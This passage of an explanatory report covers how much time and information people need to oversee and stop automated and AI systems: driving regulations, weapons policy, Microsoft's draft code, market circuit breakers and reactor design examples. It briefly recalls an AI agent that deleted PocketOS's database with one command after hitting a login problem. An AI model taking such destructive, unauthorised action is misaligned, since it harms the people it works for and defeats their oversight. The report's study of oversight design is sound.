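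Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements, guidance and worked examples in three parts. It was still a draft in 2025, and the ISO catalogue lists its current status. A technical specification is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding.

### Ten seconds in a car

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on roads such as motorways while the driver does something else. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

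The 10 seconds are therefore the time between a request and the start of braking, not the time before a crash. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a halt, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, it covers roughly 361 metres during the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking, which takes about 9 seconds. For an event it can plan for, such as the end of the motorway section where it may drive itself, the car would need to issue the request at least 524 metres ahead to be able to stop in time.

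This combination of a time budget and a safe state is more convincing than the 10 seconds alone. Most drivers in experiments start to steer or brake well within 10 seconds, but a few take much longer, and steadying the car in its lane takes longer still. Under Regulation 157, the car stops if the driver is too slow, which avoids an immediate crash, although stopping on a motorway is dangerous too.

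The regulation deals with understanding only indirectly. The car must check that the driver is in the seat and available, based on signs such as eye movements and use of the controls. A driver can pass all these checks without knowing that a lorry is about to overtake.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted broader rules for cars, buses and lorries that do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for. The rules cover vehicles that need a person to take over and, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports, fully driverless ones. A vehicle with no fallback driver can't give a person time to take over, so it has to reach a safe state unaided.

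Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that these vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer has to show this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the vehicle must also manage transitions between automated and manual control. Neither these two accounts nor the one from UN News gives a minimum time that a person must have to take over.

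That fits the general approach. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the work explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests. A fixed number of seconds is easy to check but may be too short for a difficult junction and needlessly long for an empty road. A safety case can account for these differences, but the result depends on how critically the authority reads it.

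In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on the disputed question of what counts as "sufficient" testing of the response when the automated system can no longer continue. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would explain its choice of scenarios and justify their number. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) notes that the revised text no longer refers to numbers of users or to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. If regulators accept this, a manufacturer might test many situations on few people, and a test in which all five drivers take over in time provides little evidence about the slowest driver in a hundred.

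The rules come in two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States, Canada and China can use as a template but do not have to adopt. The other is a UN Regulation, which will bind the countries that apply it, including Japan and those of the European Union. The UN Regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, according to the official notification (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the UN Regulation.

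### Weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which targets.

The directive requires that trained operators be able to readily understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. It addresses time in its definition of a supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions.

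Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. However, the directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. The exemption makes military sense because such a weapon is useless if it fires too late. But operators also have the least time to spot a friendly aircraft in these conditions, as in the Patriot shootdowns.

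International rules are less specific. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. These limits can give people time to intervene. For example, a weapon that switches itself off after ten minutes can't do unintended damage for longer than that. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. It was due to report to a conference in November 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force when the conference began.

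### Microsoft's draft code

Companies can also set rules for their own models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

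A model that accepts shutdown lets an overseer stop it, but this doesn't give the overseer the understanding or time needed to do so. Accepting shutdown would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent needed only one command to delete it. The rule about failing a task might have saved the database, because a model that followed that rule should have stopped at the login problem and reported it. No one outside Microsoft is required to check whether its models follow the code, and Microsoft can change the code.

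### Where the texts give a time

| Text | Time for a person to understand or intervene | Who must show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Implied by "effectively" and by the aim of preventing risks | Provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Implied at most, by "necessary support" | Deployer |
| Draft European standard prEN 18229-3 | Has a clause on reaction time, with no number in its heading | Provider, if it chooses to use the standard |
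| GDPR, Article 22 | Implied by the guidelines; the one-month limit is for answering requests | Organisation responsible for the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Implied by "meaningful" | Organisation responsible for the decision |
| IEC 61508 | Engineers calculate a number for each hazard | Company that claims conformity |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | None | Nobody, because it contains no requirements |
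| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop, except in a severe failure | Manufacturer |
| UN rules on automated driving, 2026 | Implied by the duty to manage transitions; no number in the published summaries | Manufacturer, through its safety case |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Implied by stopping an attack before unacceptable damage | Military developers and commanders |
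| UN expert group's 2023 conclusions on weapons | Implied by limits on how long a weapon operates | Nobody, because they are not binding |
| Microsoft's draft code | None | Microsoft, to itself |

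## Designing and testing a safety-related system so that people can intervene

Most laws and standards leave companies to work out how much time an overseer needs. An engineer could do this in five steps:

1. List the AI's decisions and the hazards each one could create.
2. Calculate the time margin for each hazard, meaning the time available minus the time required.
3. Check what the overseer can know without relying on the AI.
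4. Choose a form of control that suits the time margin and the overseer's knowledge.
5. Test the result on real people, and return to an earlier step if they fail.

A team that starts with step 4 because an "approve" button is easy to add may discover only after an accident that nobody had time to use it.

### Hazards and what the overseer can know

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's methods to AI. Leveson is an engineer who studies accidents in systems that run on software. She defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, an overheated reactor is a hazard, and an error in an AI's temperature forecast is one of many possible causes.

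Leveson also describes four ways in which a controller can go wrong. They apply to people as well as to AI:

| Error | The AI that controls the cooling | The operator who overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Lowers the flow when the reaction is at its hottest | Closes the wrong valve |
| Missing action | Doesn't raise the flow as the mixture warms | Ignores the alarm |
| Wrong timing | Raises the flow too late | Restores the flow too late |
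| Action that stops too soon or lasts too long | Lowers the flow again before the mixture has cooled | Reconnects the AI before the mixture has cooled |

The team then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as a minimum flow of cooling water while the reaction is running. Dobbe considers it dangerous to rely solely on the AI's model to satisfy every constraint. A separate, conventional device should therefore enforce the minimum flow, regardless of the AI's output.

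For step 3, Dobbe lists what any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system and a model of how the system behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. For instance, the reactor's operator has to know that the mixture takes 3 minutes to respond to extra water and that the AI may lower the flow to save energy.

A simple check is to switch off the AI's screen in a simulator and see whether the operator can still tell that the mixture is overheating. If not, the operator has no independent information about the hazard.

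### Four forms of control

John McDermid's article for the University of York describes four forms of human control, from the most direct to the least.

| Form of control | What the designers must prove |
|---|---|
| Human override | Overseers have enough time, independent information and skill, and will act when they should |
| Automatic off switch | The switch detects dangerous behaviour reliably and early enough in every situation, and shutting down is itself safe |
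| Automatic move to a safe state | The system can keep operating safely until it gets there, even if parts of it fail, including the AI |
| Decision whether to deploy | There is good enough evidence that the system is safe, ethical and legal, and the people who approve it can judge that evidence |

An override can be brief or partial, without shutting the automation down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes several overrides of this kind. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while children walk past, take over the steering for a moment, or tell the car to keep further from a tree this time. The automation then resumes by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on.

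Letting the AI resume control automatically suits a parked car better than a reactor, where the AI might reduce the cooling again while the mixture is still hot. In a reactor, the operator should have to reconnect the AI deliberately, and the screen should show clearly whether the operator or the AI is in control. Herrmann also points out that if people have to intervene routinely, it makes more sense to replace or reconfigure the AI.

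If overseers have no independent information, McDermid wants about as much proof for the software as for an automatic off switch. This rule is useful because it stops a company from claiming that its software needs less testing just because a person oversees it.

An automatic off switch is suitable when stopping is safe and people are too slow to intervene. Some systems, such as a ship at sea, can't simply stop. The ship can carry on to port or stay where it is until a rescue crew arrives, and the designers have to show that it can do so safely even when something has broken. McDermid considers this the hardest of the four to prove.

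The least direct form of control is deciding whether to deploy the system. Since people can always refuse, McDermid concludes that human control is always possible. This is true only in a weak sense of "control", because whoever approved an airbag can't intervene during a crash. The decision also gives people little control if they are under pressure to approve the system or can't withdraw their approval when new evidence arrives.

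### Trading halts as automatic off switches

McDermid's example of an automatic off switch is a stock exchange that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, on a US government website for investors, describes two kinds of halt:

- All trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. (These two halts don't apply from 3:25 in the afternoon.) At 20%, trading stops for the day.
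- Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

A much shorter pause seems to have helped on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A contract that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen about 5% in four and a half minutes when the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter and change orders, and credits it with the recovery.

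Few people can work out in five seconds why a market is crashing, but the pause could still help because it only had to interrupt a chain of automatic selling. However, this was a single event, and CME was judging its own software. FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, reported that the market hadn't fully recovered, since far fewer orders than before were waiting to be filled. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of a committee advising regulators thought five seconds had worked well but might be too short after major news.

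It can be hard to decide when an off switch should act. South Korea's exchange has a two-stage system for its main market, the KOSPI. The first stage, called a sidecar, applies when the price of contracts that track 200 leading shares moves by 5% and stays there for a minute. The exchange then suspends computer-generated "program" orders in the same direction for five minutes. The second stage, a circuit breaker, halts all trading for 20 minutes if the main index falls 8% for over a minute. A 10-minute auction then sets a single price at which to restart, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

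The one-minute wait filters out brief jumps in price. How long a switch can safely wait depends on how quickly the harm grows. Knight Capital's faulty router made about 1,500 trades a second, so a one-minute wait would have let through about 90,000 of them.

The main market had 49 sidecars by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). On two days in July, prices kept falling after the sidecar until the circuit breaker halted all trading (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). The exchange used its tenth circuit breaker of the year on 6 November (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*) and used sidecars on two trading days in a row later that month (The Korea Times, 2026, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for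 KOSPI on sharp fall*).

These figures don't prove that the sidecar is useless. Share prices may fall because companies are worth less, which is not a malfunction, and Im notes that it is difficult to distinguish a real disruption from a temporary imbalance using the mechanism alone. A reactor's designers have an easier job because they can calculate the temperature at which it becomes dangerous. Still, the sidecar's current rules date from 2001, when algorithms did much less of the trading. If an emergency device starts operating about once a week, its designers should check whether their original assumptions still hold.

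Stopping can also do harm. Lee cites critics who say that orders pile up during a pause and then flood the market, and that traders may rush to sell before the pause begins. The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could interfere with the market's ability to set prices.

The evidence from four US halts in March 2020 is more favourable. The World Federation of Exchanges, which has an interest in the result because it represents exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Four halts in one month, at the start of a pandemic, are too little evidence to settle whether halts calm markets. At the SEC's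 request, the exchanges formed the MWCB Working Group to study the halts, and it produced the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Any company with an automatic off switch could likewise investigate each activation.

Hong Kong uses a gentler method. Trading continues for five minutes, but only within a price band. This gives people time to reconsider while still letting them trade.

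Finally, the mechanism that halts a system can itself fail. In June 2024, a software change to a price feed wrongly halted trading in about 40 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, which had closed at $627,400, appeared to trade at $185.10. Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke (2024), in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*, reported that the feed's operator resolved the problem after about 45 minutes by switching to a backup data centre. The backup ran a different version of the software, and an identical copy might have had the same fault. The exchange also said it would cancel the bad Berkshire trades, but an explosion at a chemical plant can't be reversed in this way.

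### Ways to gain time

In the reactor example, the operator's response takes effect a minute too late. One remedy is a rate limit, which restricts how fast the AI can change the cooling. If halving that limit makes the mixture warm half as fast, the mixture takes twice as long to reach any given temperature.

| | Original reactor (minutes) | With the rate limit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the alarm | 4 | 8 |
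| Response, including 3 minutes for the cooling to take effect | 12 | 12 |
| Time required | 16 | 20 |
| Time available | 15 | 30 |
| Time margin | −1 | 10 |

The rate limit also increases the time required, by 4 minutes, because the alarm sounds later. The time available increases by 15 minutes, so the time margin still grows by 11 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the mixture warms by the same number of degrees every minute and that the rate limit halves that number. But if the AI reduces the flow gradually, the shortage of cooling grows and heat accumulates, so the temperature rises roughly with the square of the time. Halving the speed at which the flow falls then multiplies the times to the alarm and the deadline by only about 1.41, the square root of 2. The alarm would sound after 5.7 minutes and the deadline would come after 21.2, leaving a margin of about 3.5 minutes instead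 of 10. A reaction that speeds up as it warms could leave even less, so the engineers need to simulate it.

Even a 10-minute margin may be too small. The NRC's experts roughly doubled the time that crews took in demonstrations. Doubling the operator's 9 minutes of work gives 18, and adding 8 minutes for the alarm and 3 for the cooling makes 29, just under the 30 available. But if the operator also needs a minute to disconnect the AI, the doubled work takes 20 minutes and the total is 31, which is over the limit. The engineers could lower the alarm setting so that it sounds after 6 minutes, which would bring the total back to 29.

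A rate limit also slows the AI when it needs to act fast. If too much cooling isn't dangerous, the engineers could limit only how quickly the AI reduces cooling and let it add cooling at full speed. A minimum flow may be better, because if the reactor is stable at that flow, the AI can't overheat it by lowering the flow, even slowly.

Earlier alarms cost less to install but tend to produce more false alarms. If the gas in the para-xylene plant's compressor warms by 4 degrees a minute, lowering the alarm setting from 80°C to 70°C gives the operator 12.5 minutes to respond instead of 10. But 70°C is much closer to the normal 62°C, so harmless fluctuations may set off the alarm. Operators who hear it every day may stop hurrying, which would use up the extra 2.5 minutes.

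A holding period delays an action so that somebody can review it. It has to be long enough to cover the time in the queue and a slow review. The designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. If doing nothing is safe, the proposed action should lapse, since otherwise actions will go ahead unreviewed when the reviewer is sick or overworked. A holding period also delays good actions, so it suits a software update better than an ambulance dispatch.

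An AI can also make a change in stages. A hospital might let it adjust the settings of two infusion pumps, wait a day, and only then let it adjust the other hundred. This delays any benefit to patients, and a small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in the first 100.

Reversible actions give people the most time to intervene, because people can correct them after they take effect. For this, the company needs to keep backups or the previous version, and to practise restoring them. Some effects remain even after the company restores the earlier state, such as the drug that a hospital's pump delivered before its old settings were restored.

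### Ways to gain understanding

More time doesn't help an overseer who lacks useful information. A second thermometer that the AI doesn't use gives the reactor's operator an independent reading, but the plant has to buy and maintain it. The two readings will sometimes differ, so the plant could treat any disagreement as a reason to add cooling, or add a third thermometer and follow whichever two agree, although three thermometers of the same make in the same pipe may still fail together.

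A display can also show predicted consequences, for example that the mixture will pass the point of no return in 11 minutes. This spares the operator some arithmetic and shows how urgent the problem is. But if the prediction comes from the AI, it may repeat the AI's mistake in a more persuasive form. A simple physical model, separate from the AI, would be a better source, although somebody has to update it as the plant changes.

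Uncertainty displays show how confident the AI is. They are useful only if that confidence matches the results, so that about nine in ten of the outputs marked 90% are correct. Engineers can check this on old cases, but the check is weak evidence about conditions that those cases don't include. The most dangerous errors may be those the AI marks with high confidence, and an overseer who has learned to rely on high confidence ratings will probably let them through.

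The engineers can also reduce approval fatigue by asking for fewer approvals and choosing more carefully which decisions need one. For example, an AI might make 200 decisions an hour, of which 10 are dangerous. A reviewer who has to rush through all 200 might catch 30% of the dangerous ones, or 3 an hour. If simple rules instead select 14 decisions an hour, based on how much harm each could do, the reviewer can spend three minutes on each. If those 14 include 8 of the dangerous decisions and the reviewer, working carefully, catches 80% of them, the reviewer stops about 6 an hour in 42 minutes of work.

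However, nobody looks at the 2 dangerous decisions that the rules missed. The reviewer should therefore also check a few of the remaining decisions at random. These checks will rarely catch an error in time, but over several weeks they can reveal what the rules miss.

Participants in the grading workshops by Faas and colleagues also liked to concentrate on borderline cases. Human judgement is useful for borderline test scores, but a safety-related system also needs checks on decisions that look clear-cut and would do great harm if wrong.

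### Staffing, practice and authority to stop

Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight takes deliberate effort. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and set aside time for the work.

Continuous oversight requires more people than managers may expect. One control-room seat must be staffed for 168 hours a week. If each operator works 40 hours a week, but is away from the seat for a fifth of them because of training, leave or sickness, the plant needs 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 operators, so it must employ six. A second person on each shift doubles the requirement to 10.5, so the plant must employ eleven.

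Those six operators will get little practice, so their skills will fade. If the AI makes one dangerous error a year, each operator will deal with one about every six years. The IET considers training for abnormal conditions necessary wherever a system can't reach a safe state automatically. Regular simulator sessions are expensive because someone else has to cover the operator's shift, but a plant that can't afford them shouldn't rely on the operator to intervene.

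The operator also needs authority to stop the AI without asking permission. If the operator of the redesigned reactor must first spend 5 minutes reaching a manager, the time margin falls from 10 minutes to 5. Written criteria for stopping the AI would help, since the staff at Knight had none while the company's losses grew.

Formal authority to intervene is of little use if people are penalised for using it. If a plant deducts the cost of a needless shutdown from the shift's bonus, its operators learn to wait. The plant would do better to accept some needless shutdowns and review them without blame. If they become frequent, it should look for a better alarm or AI before telling operators to be less cautious.

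### Testing the people

The engineers can now test whether real operators can do what the design requires. In the redesigned reactor, the alarm sounds after 8 minutes and the water takes 3 minutes to work, so an operator has at most 19 minutes after the alarm to restore the flow. A timed drill should start with the AI's simulated error, not with an instructor announcing a problem, and should include disconnecting the AI.

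The spread of the results matters as much as the average. If operators take 9 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and their times follow a log-normal distribution, about 7 in 1,000 will take longer than 19 minutes. If the standard deviation is 5 minutes instead, about 45 in 1,000 will be too slow. A handful of drills can't measure such rare failures precisely, but a few very slow responses are a reason to redesign the alarm or the procedure.

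Drills should also involve different crews. One crew in five might be unable to do the job, perhaps because nobody on it has trained on the new control panel, while the others always succeed. A company that tested one randomly chosen crew 29 times would then have an 80% chance of seeing no failures. If it tested ten crews once each, the chance of missing the problem would fall to about 11%. The IET lists distraction, noise, temperature, fatigue and illness among the factors that affect people's performance, so some drills should take place at night and near the end of a shift.

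Planted errors test whether overseers notice a problem that sets off no alarm. Engineers can insert them into a simulator or into a copy of the AI's output that controls nothing. The errors should include the kinds of failure the hazard analysis found, such as a stuck thermometer, plausible but bad advice, and an AI that undoes the operator's correction.

Tests should also include many correct outputs, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The results then show the share of errors corrected and the share of correct outputs overridden. Both are necessary for the accuracy calculation. If the planted errors are of similar difficulty, an overseer who catches 70 of 100 has a true detection rate of about 60% to 79%, with 95% confidence. Ten planted errors would give a much wider range.

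Testing creates a risk that an operator will mistake a real emergency for a drill. Holding drills in separate rooms, or clearly signalling when a drill has ended, reduces this risk. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and managers should use the results to improve the design before using them to judge anyone.

### The assurance case

The results of the drills and planted errors become evidence in the assurance case, the documented argument that the system is safe. For the redesigned reactor, the part about human override might look like this:

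| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't lower the cooling faster than the limit | Tests in which the AI requests the fastest possible change | A software update can alter the limit |
| The alarm sounds within 8 minutes | Simulations of the fastest drift, and tests of a thermometer that the AI doesn't use | The mixture warms faster than the simulations assumed |
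| Operators restore the flow within 19 minutes of the alarm | Timed drills with varied crews | Only volunteers or day shifts took part |
| The extra water takes effect within 3 minutes and the AI can't undo the correction | Tests on the plant and of the disconnect switch | The AI can reconnect itself |

The last column is important because the people who write an assurance case usually want it approved. An independent reviewer should look for reasons each claim might be false. McDermid notes that a regulator often has to approve the case, and warns that regulators need the knowledge and skills to do so.

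The case must also quantify how often the operators fail. If the AI starts a dangerous drift once in ten years and operators fail to stop one drift in ten, an explosion will occur about once a century. A company that accepts no more than one explosion in 10,000 years needs other safeguards that reduce the risk by a further factor of 100. Operators are unlikely to achieve that reduction alone, since even the best figure in HSE's table is one failure in 100, only a tenfold improvement.

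The IET organises its guidance around ten "pillars of assurance", such as data, security and human factors, and advises engineers to consider them together. For example, a security update that adds a password to the control panel may take up time that the operator needs to intervene. The IET also wants engineers to assess any change that affects safety and then run new tests. A company that updates its AI should therefore check which claims in the assurance case depend on the old version and repeat the drills for those claims.

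### When no design gives enough time

If the margin stays negative, or the overseer can't practically get independent information, the company should stop counting human override as a safeguard. It can keep a stop button, which may occasionally help, but the assurance case must not depend on it.

The best alternative is to remove the hazard. A reactor that holds less material at a time may be unable to explode whatever the AI does, though it will also produce less. Failing that, a conventional device can restrict the AI to settings that are always safe, or an automatic off switch can protect the plant without human action. If stopping is dangerous, the system needs a way to reach a safe state automatically.

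The company can also restrict where it uses the AI. Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the car's system was not designed to identify the crossing lorry. Dobbe suggests either ensuring that the system can detect such predictable hazards or limiting it to situations where its errors can't create a hazard. Restricting it to roads without crossing traffic would remove this hazard, but not others, such as stopped cars.

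The AI could also plan but not act. The reactor's AI could propose the next day's cooling schedule in the afternoon, and an engineer could run it through a simulation before the morning shift. The plant would lose the energy savings from adjusting the flow every minute but keep those from a better schedule.

If none of this works, people can keep control only by refusing to deploy the system. Refusing can also lead to deaths if the existing system is more dangerous than the new one. Decision-makers should therefore compare the AI with what it would replace, using the same standard of evidence for both. The comparison is easy for the reactor, because the plant already runs safely without the AI and would lose only some savings on its energy bill by continuing to do so.
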